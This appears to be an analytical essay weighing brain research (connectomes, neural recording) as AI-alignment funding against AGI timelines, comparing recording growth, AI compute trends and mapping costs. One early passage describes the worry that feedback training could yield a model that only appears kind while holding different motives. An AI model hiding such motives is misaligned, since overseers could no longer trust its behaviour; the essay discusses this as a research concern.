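# Funding brain research as AI alignment work: the case for and against, given AI timelines

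## What it means to fund brain research for AI safety

Safety-motivated neuroscience is brain research that people fund or do because it might make advanced AI safer. Its supporters observe that people have general intelligence and also, for the most part, care about one another. If scientists learned how the brain produces this care, engineers might be able to build something similar into machines. The standard objection is that AI is advancing faster than brain science, so the answer will probably come too late to use.

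A funder with a fixed sum to spend on making AI safe has to choose what to fund without knowing when the AI in question will arrive. One option is a five-year, $150 million programme that IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed. It would produce complete wiring maps of five small-mammal brains, from mice, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, whose social instincts differ sharply. Another option is to pay people who work on AI systems themselves, as the British government's AI Security Institute has done through *The Alignment Project*, with grants of up to £1 million. The brain maps would cost as much as roughly a hundred grants of that size.

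The comparison is a little unfair to IFP, which wants Congress to fund brain maps by raising the National Science Foundation's budget. That new appropriation would take nothing away from alignment researchers. But if a philanthropist pays for brain maps with money already set aside for AI safety, less is left for other safety work.

### Alignment and reward

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its designers or users intend. One of the main tools for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a chatbot's answers, for example by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer turns many such ratings into a number called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the network to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

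IFP objects that training with human raters works on a model's outward behaviour and seems to leave its inner drives untouched, so the model might turn out like a sociopath who has learned to pass for kind. This can't be literally true, because training works entirely by changing the network's internal weights. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because raters see only the model's answers. Two networks with quite different motives earn the same reward if they give the same answers, and the difference shows up later, in a situation the raters never tried.

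*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a hundred-page roadmap of ways neuroscience might help, classes this as "specification", which means getting AI systems to "do what we mean, not what we say". Brains are relevant because mammals also learn from reward, and evolution set their reward signals. Those signals push animals towards bonding, parenting and play as well as food. According to IFP, nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal species.

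### When AGI might come

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so a person's AI timelines are best understood as a probability distribution over years, with some chance that it arrives by 2030, some that it arrives between 2030 and 2035, and some that it arrives much later or never.

For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", a milestone that should come before AGI. This is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Halstead gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the group's model results of 70% and nearly 90%. These forecasts assume that work goes as fast as is technically feasible,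 with no government intervention to slow it.

People often boil a distribution down to its median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), got a very different answer from its panel of experts, whose median forecast was AGI by 2050. Definitions don't obviously explain the gap. The panel's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The AI Futures Project wants AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is if anything a higher bar on ability. (The panel's question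 does have one odd extra hurdle, which is that more than half the panellists must agree that AGI exists.)

So informed people differ by two decades. There is some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone, including AI experts, had expected slower progress. But forecasters who underestimate short-term progress may still be right about the decade in which AGI arrives.

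### Recording a brain and mapping one

Most of the money in any large brain project goes on two kinds of measurement, and neither can stand in for the other.

Neural recording means measuring the activity of individual neurons in a living brain, with electrodes or a microscope. fMRI and EEG don't count because they cover the whole brain but can't pick out single cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) says electrodes can record several thousand neurons at once. Microscopes that detect calcium changes in active cells can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but with less precise timing. No method can yet record the individual electrical pulses of nearly all the neurons in any animal.

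A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain, or part of one, and of the synapses that join them. Making one requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The resulting wiring diagram contains little information about which chemicals a given synapse uses or how strongly it acts.

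In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how much the wiring diagram leaves out, using a tiny worm that has the most mature connectome of any animal. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms. They then used a computer model with connections taken from the connectome to predict the responses. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but the overall fit was so poor that R² was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

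The predictions were poor partly because a wiring diagram doesn't establish whether a connection excites or inhibits, and partly because some signals bypass the wiring. Neurons with no direct connection influenced each other, sometimes in less than a second, by releasing peptides that drift through the surrounding fluid. When the team repeated the test in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the model's predictions improved but were still poor. This matters for anyone hoping to infer motives from a wiring diagram, because peptides such as oxytocin play a large part in mammalian bonding. IFP's plan would label the transmitters and cell types in its maps, which ought to help, though the worm results don't show whether it would help enough.

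Recordings alone are also ambiguous, because when one neuron fires and another responds, the signal may have taken any of several paths. In the worm, neurons that influenced each other were on average about two links apart. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passively recorded activity often fits many different models of the same circuit, and that datasets with both structure and activity from one animal are extremely rare. Explaining how a circuit works requires both, so a funder who pays for a connectome still needs recordings of activity.

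### How brain research might help

The most directly appealing approach is to find the brain circuits behind social motives and copy them. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, points out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that social animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and suggests that their instincts could inspire approaches to alignment. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the idea more specific in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He expects brain-like AGI to have an explicit reward function, comparable to the drives that come from the brain's mostly innate "steering subsystem", and considers designing that function the central unsolved problem. Other researchers would train AI on recordings of human brain activity, hoping that a system that represents the world as people do will also interpret instructions as people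 do. Neuroscience methods can also be applied to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks. Some researchers want to pursue whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as it would. The Foresight Institute funds this kind of research and takes proposals on emulation, fine-tuning on neural data, brain-inspired architectures and interpretability tools.

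These ideas are mostly not well developed. Mineault and colleagues divide the field into eight proposals and describe many of them as being in "embryonic form", scattered through white papers, blog posts and short talks. They say this candidly in their introduction, even though they wrote partly for funders in AI safety.

They also acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and that a faithful copy of a human brain would do the same. They propose copying selectively, for example by including the capacity for cooperation but not the tribalism. That seems right, but it makes the job harder, because an engineer has to know which parts of the brain do what and hope that the good parts still work without the bad ones. Nobody knows yet whether kindness to friends and hostility to strangers run on separate circuits.

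A funder should also know that the two people behind IFP's proposal have ties to organisations that would be natural candidates to do the work. One co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up time-limited non-profits to build scientific tools. The other runs E11 Bio, one of those non-profits, which aims to make connectomes cheaper. People from both organisations also helped write the roadmap. They probably know the costs better than anyone.

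### The timing objection

The objection is that AGI may arrive before the neuroscience is ready. A discovery about how voles form bonds helps with AI safety only if it reaches the developers of the most powerful AI systems before they train those systems.

In their summary of the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues agree with the criticism that traditional neuroscience "has historically moved far too slowly" to affect how AI gets built in the time available. They propose speeding it up with better instruments and far more data.

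If the money arrived in January 2027, about as soon as anyone could hope, IFP's schedule would have the first complete map, of a male mouse, ready at the end of 2028. Work on labelling the reward circuits would fill 2029. In 2030 the programme would add three more species and invite alignment researchers to search the maps for steering circuits. The final datasets would come out at the end of 2031. On Halstead's forecast, the automated coder will more likely than not exist before the 2030 search begins. The alignment work also starts only with that search. Someone would still have to explain what a promising circuit does, turn the explanation into a training method, and persuade an AI company to use it.

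Much of this schedule is serial time, which extra money can't shorten because one step has to wait for another. The schedule is not unusually slow. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), and questions remain about whether the twin is useful or feasible.

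At least one organisation has acted on this reasoning. AE Studio, a consulting company, used to put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, on the theory that people with enhanced abilities would be better able to solve alignment. It then shifted towards technical alignment work, "given shortening timelines". AE Studio faced the same trade-off, although it had been trying to enhance people rather than find the source of their motives.

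The objection depends on probabilities, so it doesn't settle the case. Halstead's forecast is rather early, yet it still gives a one in five chance that even the automated coder won't have arrived by January 2035. If AGI comes in 2050, a programme that ends in 2031 will have finished almost two decades earlier. Projects can also produce something useful before they finish.

### Five tests for a project

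Whether a particular piece of brain research deserves safety money comes down to five questions.

1. Does the result arrive in time? The clock has to include everything after the last measurement, up to the day an AI developer changes how it trains its systems.
2. Is it useful if it does? A map of a vole's hypothalamus is a long way from a reward function for a machine. Much depends on what AGI turns out to be. Byrnes has in mind a system that learns roughly as brains do, and doesn't count today's language models as AGI. If AGI grows out of language models anyway, it is less clear where a copy of an innate drive would go.
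3. Would it happen anyway? Governments already fund brain research for the sake of health, and Congress gave the National Institutes of Health several years of money for the BRAIN Initiative. IFP argues that nobody in the private sector will pay for open connectomes, because no single company could capture most of the benefit.
4. Could another method get it sooner? In an artificial network, a researcher can read every unit and every weight, and edit them at will. Mineault and colleagues call AI interpretability "in a sense, an ideal neuroscience" for this reason, which is awkward for anyone asking for money to study the other kind.
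5. Does it also speed up dangerous AI? Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that wiring maps would reveal more about motivation than about the brain's learning algorithms, and so would help alignment more than they help capabilities. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the opposite argument about emulation, while allowing that connectomics may be an exception.

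The first four answers multiply. Suppose a funder gives a project a 40% chance of finishing in time, a 20% chance of being useful if it does, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have got the same result soon enough, by this method or another. The chance that the money makes a difference is then 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4%. These inputs are invented, but they show how much a disagreement about timelines can matter. A colleague who expects AI to advance sooner might lower the first figure to 10% and accept the rest, which gives 1%. Either chance might make the grant a good or terrible use of money, depending on what the same money would have achieved in other alignment grants. The fifth answer is subtracted from the total, because a finding can make AI more capable even if nobody ever turns it into a safeguard.

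## How fast neural recording grows compared with AI computing power

A simple version of the timing objection is that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles about every seven years, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Seven years is probably too long even for electrodes, and the estimate was never meant to cover microscopes. AI computing power still grows much faster on any reasonable estimate, but how much that matters depends on what a funder wants to learn about the brain.

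### A Moore's law for neurons

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated the original figure in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011). According to Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they collected 56 studies from about five decades, starting with the single electrodes of the 1950s, and plotted the largest number of neurons anyone had recorded simultaneously against the year. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay roughly on a straight line, indicating exponential growth. The slope gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years. Stevenson and Kording compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

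They also forecast that physiologists would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Those 15 years have passed, and the forecast was, if anything, slightly low. Labs routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that carry thousands of recording sites.

Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. A review of Neuropixels probes gives 6.7 years, and Stevenson has since lowered his estimate to 6 years. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, added newer recordings to the plot and found that electrode recordings had followed the predicted trend, while microscope recordings had exceeded it.

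The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault then refitted their data on the blog xcorr. The usual straight-line fit gives every recording equal weight. Mineault used a Poisson regression, which gives more weight to large counts and therefore to recent ones, and got a doubling time of 4.5 years for electrodes. A model in which progress accelerates seemed to fit better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. For imaging, the doubling time was a little under 2 years. Mineault's rounded guess was 3.5 years for electrodes and 2 for imaging. Stevenson redid the electrode analysis with slightly different models and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years.

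The 3.5-year guess hasn't held up well. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues used a language model to find more papers, fitted the recordings made after 1990, and estimated doubling times of 5.2 ± 0.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 ± 0.2 years for imaging. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running list of electrode records, still gives about seven years, as does *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026).

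A crude way to check these numbers is to ignore the regressions and compare each method's start and end points. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes went from recording a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025. If that means from 300 to 3,000, the number doubled 3.3 times in 17 years, or about once every five years. Calcium imaging in mice went from a few thousand neurons to about a million, doubling roughly every two years. So five years for electrodes and two for imaging seem like sensible doubling times to use.

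### What the records consist of

Zanichelli and colleagues list the largest recordings made with each method. Voltage imaging, which appears twice in the table, uses proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage instead of its calcium, so it can detect individual electrical pulses.

| Animal | Method | Neurons at once | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, head fixed | Calcium imaging | about 1,000,000 | 2 |
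| Mouse, head fixed | Calcium imaging | about 75,000 | 6–10 |
| Mouse, moving freely | Calcium imaging | about 1,000 | 15–40 |
| Mouse | Voltage imaging | over 300 | 400 |
| Mouse | Electrodes | up to a few thousand | millisecond timing |
| Larval zebrafish | Calcium imaging | over 70,000 | about 1 |
| Larval zebrafish | Voltage imaging | 25,000–33,000 | over 200 |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Calcium imaging | about 150 | 1.7 |

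In zebrafish, the calcium recording covers most of the brain and the voltage recording covers a quarter to a third. The worm recording covers about half of the worm's neurons. The million recorded mouse neurons are about 1.4% of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

They also aren't comparable with the neurons in the electrode row. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that as recording methods diversified, "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things. A microscope that looks at each cell twice a second will miss most of what a fast-firing neuron does.

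Zanichelli and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful samples per second from each, capped at 200. The million-neuron recording then yields 2 million samples a second. Electrodes that follow 3,000 neurons reach the cap and yield 600,000. The microscope therefore records more than 300 times as many neurons but only about three times as much data. By this measure, the best recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years.

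### How fast AI computing power grows

*Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found that it wasn't statistically significant and might be a lull between chip generations. With efficiency gains included, growth is faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

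The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than chip sales. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

In the 7.4 years it takes the neuron count to double, chip sales double almost ten times, growing roughly 900-fold. If the doubling time is instead 5.2 years, the newer estimate for electrodes, chip sales grow about 120-fold in that time, which reduces the contrast by a factor of seven or eight.

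Training compute is arguably a fairer comparison than quarterly chip sales, which add up purchases from all over the world. A neuron count describes the largest single experiment, and a training run is also a single project. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so it doubles twelve times, growing about 4,000-fold, in the 5.2 years that the number of neurons recorded with electrodes takes to double once.

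January 2030 is the date by which Halstead thinks the automated coder will more likely than not have arrived. If every trend continues from December 2026 until then, the growth looks like this:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded by electrodes (2011 estimate) | 7.4 years | 1.3-fold |
| Neurons recorded by electrodes (2024 estimate) | 5.2 years | 1.5-fold |
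| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6–2 years | 3- to 4-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 3.4-fold |
| AI chip computing power sold per quarter | 9 months | 17-fold |
| Compute used in frontier training | 5.2 months | 140-fold |

On anything like Halstead's timeline, then, neuroscientists will be working with roughly the instruments they have today.

Extrapolating the AI trends much further than this would be a mistake. Epoch AI expects them to continue through 2030, but the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $10 trillion in 7.4 years. The 900-fold figure for chip sales therefore illustrates the present gap well but shouldn't be used as a forecast for 2034.

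The performance a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, about as fast as imaging improves. Much of the faster growth in AI computing power comes from higher spending. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more, then spending must be growing by about two-thirds a year. This is mildly encouraging for neuroscience funders, because it suggests that recording might also improve faster with more money. Mineault and colleagues think a concerted investment could make recording improve faster than it has so far, especially for electrodes. Phone cameras and telecommunications have already helped imaging by driving down the price of good light sensors.

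### How long until someone records a whole mouse brain?

An adult mouse has 63 to 70 million neurons. Going from one million to 70 million takes just over six doublings, or about 12 years at two years per doubling. At 7.4 years per doubling it takes 45 years.

The 45-year figure is somewhat inconsistent because it starts from a microscope's record but applies the growth rate of electrodes. Electrodes start much lower, at a few thousand neurons. From 3,000 neurons, they need about 14.5 doublings, which would take 75 years at the 2024 rate and 107 years at the 2011 rate. Urai and colleagues extrapolated from their own plot in 2021 and concluded that whole-brain recording in mice was between two decades and a century away, a range that fairly reflects how uncertain the trends are.

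Twelve years is almost certainly too optimistic, and it doesn't fit with Mineault and colleagues' own forecast that imaging will reach 10 million neurons in 2035. If the count doubled every 1.6 years from a million in 2024, it would pass 100 million by then, which is more neurons than a mouse has.

Recording more neurons is hard mainly because brain tissue scatters light, so a microscope sees only the top layers. Researchers can replace the roof of a mouse's skull with curved glass, which lets them see an estimated 800,000 to 1.1 million neurons. The million-neuron recording already covers about as many cells as that window exposes. The next few doublings would have to come from deeper tissue, where imaging is much harder, and shining in more light eventually heats or damages the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain "extremely challenging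 for the foreseeable future".

The neuron count also doesn't measure how often each neuron is sampled. Recording 70 million neurons at 200 samples a second each would produce 14 billion samples a second, 7,000 times as many as the million-neuron recording. At the pace of improvement since 2008, that increase of nearly 13 doublings would take about 33 years.

Electrodes avoid the scattering problem because they go directly into the tissue, but they kill cells on the way. The neuroscientist Markus Meister calls the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded the "butcher number". It is about 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe. At that rate, nobody could record more than 29% of a brain's neurons, because the probes would have destroyed the rest. Wiring also limits existing probes, which send signals from many sites down the same wire one at a time. *Ultra-sensitive graphene-based electro-optic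 sensors for optically-multiplexed neural recording* (2026) argues that this design is reaching its limits. The paper promotes an alternative that carries the signals as light, so its claim warrants some skepticism, but the slow growth of electrode counts is consistent with it.

A new recording method could change this. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) analyzed the physical limits on each approach, including a proposed molecular "ticker tape", in which a cell would write a record of its own activity into a long molecule. Nobody had demonstrated it in neurons at the time. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was a coauthor. Stevenson and Kording listed toxicity and tissue displacement among the obstacles to recording more neurons. They granted that recording every neuron in a human brain sounded absurd, but pointed out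 that extrapolations in computing had once sounded absurd too.

The outlook is much worse for people than for mice. Large-scale calcium imaging relies on genetically modified neurons and a window in the skull, which rules it out for healthy volunteers. Single-neuron recording in humans mostly depends on patients who need brain surgery anyway. *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes* (Brown, Okorokova et al., 2026) reports the first use in humans of a longer Neuropixels probe, developed for monkeys. The researchers recorded from nine patients during operations for conditions such as epilepsy and tumours, and reached deep structures including the hippocampus without breaking a probe or causing any adverse events. This is a real advance, but it is hard to study how people come to care about each other during surgery.

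### Whether more neurons means more understanding

Even if someone recorded every neuron in a mouse, it isn't obvious how much we would learn. The worm is a discouraging precedent, since its wiring diagram predicted its signals badly even though it has only about 300 neurons.

Stevenson and Kording tested how much bigger recordings help by using data from motor and visual cortex to predict when one neuron would fire from the activity of the others. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so each doubling improved it by about the same amount. They expected accuracy to level off once a recording included most of the neurons that mattered.

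The same caution applies to AI. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while training compute has grown fivefold each year. The index's scale is arbitrary, but 900 times the computing power clearly doesn't mean 900 times the intelligence. If progress in both fields depends on doublings, the original comparison amounts to about ten doublings for AI against one for neuroscience. That is a big lead, though smaller than 900-fold against twofold suggests.

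Researchers can also answer many questions about the brain by recording far fewer neurons than it contains. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded about 150 neurons in a leech, found a pattern that predicted whether the animal would swim or crawl, and traced the pattern to a cell they could stimulate to make crawling more likely. In monkeys, a single pattern of activity across the visual cortex predicted choices almost as well as the full recording did.

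Motives may be another such case. Byrnes locates innate drives mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In a mouse, the cerebellum has about 52 million neurons, the neocortex 8.6 million and the olfactory bulb 7.2 million, which leaves at most a few million for the rest of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. A funder who wants to know where a vole's attachment to its mate comes from could therefore ignore most of the cells that the whole-brain extrapolation covers.

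The relevant neurons sit deep in the brain, beyond the view of a microscope at the surface, so researchers often have to use electrodes, the slower-growing method. Electrodes can already reveal quite a lot there, though. In a study that Urai and colleagues review, Steinmetz and colleagues used Neuropixels to record about 30,000 neurons in mice making visual judgements. They found signals about the animals' choices in many deep structures that decision researchers had overlooked.

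Social behaviour such as parenting is harder to study because it is restricted when a mouse's head is clamped under a microscope, and the relevant imaging record for a freely moving mouse is about 1,000 neurons. Researchers would also want to measure more than electrical activity, and the number of neurons recorded could keep doubling for decades without providing those other measurements. For example, fluorescent sensors now exist for oxytocin and a handful of other peptides, but chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain.

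Large recordings are still useful. They pick up rare cell types and faint signals spread over many neurons, and they can show how neurons vary together, which recording cells one at a time can't do. To find out how much the number of neurons matters, Urai and colleagues suggest removing some of the neurons from the nearly complete recordings that already exist for worms and zebrafish, and measuring how much worse the predictions get. If a tenth of the cells is enough to keep most of the accuracy, the seven-year doubling time is a much weaker reason to give up on neuroscience.

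## How fast brain wiring maps are getting cheaper

Making a connectome avoids the worst problem in neural recording, the need to keep the animal alive. Researchers can cut up a dead brain, share the pieces among twenty microscopes and spend years on the work. Mapping has also become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron.

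At $100 a neuron, mapping is still far too expensive for mammals. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, so its map would cost $7 billion. Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who are behind IFP's proposal, think a mouse connectome could soon cost about $30 million, or 43 cents a neuron. The methods they are counting on have so far worked at the necessary resolution only in small pieces of tissue.

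### From a brain to a wiring diagram

After chemically fixing the brain, technicians stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes visible under an electron microscope. They then cut it into slices, which have to be extremely thin because the narrowest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. Researchers generally want each pixel to cover 10 to 20 nanometres.

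If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images, and a few torn or missing slices can be enough to lose track of it. Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* describes a variant in which an ion beam etches away the surface of each section, nanometres at a time, and a microscope photographs each exposed layer.

The best electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these microscopes, running day and night, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. Advanced instruments of this general kind cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each.

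Software then lines up the images and traces the neurons, but it sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges parts of different neurons into one. Pyramidal neurons in the mouse cortex are among the hardest to proofread. Correcting just the nearby branches of one pyramidal axon can take about 40 hours, which would cost $400 even at $10 an hour.

### Worm, fly, fish, mouse

| What the map covers | Date | Neurons | State |
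|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | 1986 | 302 | Complete, traced by hand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | Complete |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | – | roughly 100,000 | Traced by software, with proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse, 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | Traced by software, about 2% proofread |
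| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | Complete |
| Mouse, 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus | due 2028 | – | In progress |

It took almost forty years to get from the worm to the adult fly. Progress on flies has since been quick. FlyWire, a project in which scientists and experienced proofreaders corrected the software's tracing of a female fly's brain, published its main results in October 2024. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports a map from Harvard and Princeton that includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The male fly followed in September 2026, and took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. (The LMB is the Cambridge laboratory where biologists mapped the worm.)

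The proportional increase in neurons from fly to mouse is nearly as big as from worm to fly. The male fly has about 550 times as many neurons as the worm, and a mouse has about 420 times as many as the fly.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex comes from MICrONS, which an American intelligence research agency started in the hope of improving machine learning. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* describes the project as more than seven years of work by more than 150 scientists. The project's software found 523 million connections in the sample, which is only about 0.2% of a mouse brain. Almost all of the sample still needs proofreading.

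The next step up is a $33 million project, led by Harvard, to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of a mouse's hippocampal region in five years, which would be 2–3% of the brain (Januszewski, 2023, *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*). It is part of BRAIN CONNECTS, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme. The NIH was spending $150 million on 11 such projects, the same amount IFP wants for five whole brains.

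Three years later, the hippocampus map doesn't seem to be finished. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called the male fly map "the largest brain map to date" and described work on mice as ongoing. The project has until 2028, so it isn't late. But the NIH is still looking for better methods. Its call for proposals, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, asks for scalable mapping technologies and anticipates a ten-year programme. The deadline is February 2027.

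At the hippocampus project's rate of $33 million for 10 to 15 cubic millimetres, mapping a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres with current methods would cost roughly $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Much of the grant pays for developing tools that later projects can reuse, which inflates this estimate, but the estimate also leaves out the computing and analysis that Google provides without NIH money.

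### Where the money goes

Wellcome, a British foundation that funds medical research, published the best-known estimate of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain in 2023. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, and the work would take up to 17 years, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Payne, who runs E11 Bio, adapted the estimate in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), which puts aligning the images and tracing the neurons at $400 million a year for two years.

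Payne writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. The share calculated from the numbers above is between 86% and 95%, but either way, paying people to fix the software's mistakes costs far more than all the microscopes.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. The male fly's neurons took about half an hour of labour each, and at that rate a mouse would take 18,000 person-years. Wellcome's estimate is more than five times that, but the gap seems reasonable because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. According to Payne, a mouse brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's but has only 420 times as many neurons.

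The dollar figure is less certain than the labour figure. Dividing $7–21 billion by 100,000 person-years gives $70,000 to $210,000 per proofreader per year. At $10 an hour, the same work would cost about $2 billion.

New software called PATHFINDER reportedly lets proofreaders get through 84 times as much work in the same time on high-quality images. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost at most $250 million. Imaging, aligning and tracing would still cost about $1 billion, so faster proofreading alone wouldn't bring the cost of a mouse brain map down to $30 million.

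The historical trend is also too slow to support the low estimate. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, halving about every five years. At that pace, getting from $100 to 43 cents would take almost eight more halvings, or about 40 years, but IFP's schedule has the first mouse map ready two years after funding starts. This trend is a crude measure because it compares a worm with a fish. Costs can also fall suddenly when someone invents a better method, and the low estimate depends on that happening.

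### What has to work for a $30 million mouse

Marblestone and Payne want to replace electron microscopes with light microscopes, which are much cheaper. But an ordinary light microscope can't separate things less than about 250 nanometres apart, several times the width of a thin axon.

Expansion microscopy solves this problem by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a thin piece of tissue in a gel that swells in water, treat the tissue so that it no longer holds together, and add water. The gel expands evenly in all directions and carries the proteins with it. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 16 nanometres apart are about 250 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

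LICONN, a method published in 2025, maps brain wiring with light microscopy. It resolved details of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex and hippocampus, and software and proofreaders could trace the neurons about as accurately as they can with electron microscopy. Google, whose researchers worked on it with a group in Austria, stresses that it needs only widely available microscopes.

The volumes imaged were tiny. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so a single microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. A hundred microscopes could do it in less than four years. Faster light microscopes exist, and some have already imaged entire expanded mouse brains, but at lower resolution.

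Expanding large pieces of tissue evenly is also difficult. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists a grant to show that regions larger than a cubic millimetre can expand 16-fold, which it describes as about ten times the state of the art. A mouse brain is 500 times larger than a cubic millimetre, although researchers could expand it in slabs.

The other part of the plan is PRISM, E11 Bio's method for helping software tell neurons apart. In an ordinary image every neuron is grey, so software has to identify each one by following its shape. PRISM uses genetic methods to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 protein tags, which works like a barcode running through the whole cell. Technicians stain for a few tags at a time, photograph the tissue, wash out the stain and repeat. If an axon disappears into a damaged patch and an axon with the same barcode comes out the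 other side, the software can join them.

Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 262,144 possible barcodes. A mouse has about 270 times that many neurons, so many neurons would share a barcode. This may not be a serious problem, because neurons with the same barcode can be confused only where they pass close to each other. E11 Bio also plans to add more tags.

Getting the barcodes into the neurons looks harder. Researchers usually deliver the genes with viruses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an injection into the bloodstream as a promising advance, but it reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The tags may also spread unevenly, so that the far end of an axon shows a slightly different barcode from the cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that whole-brain connectomics with barcodes isn't yet possible.

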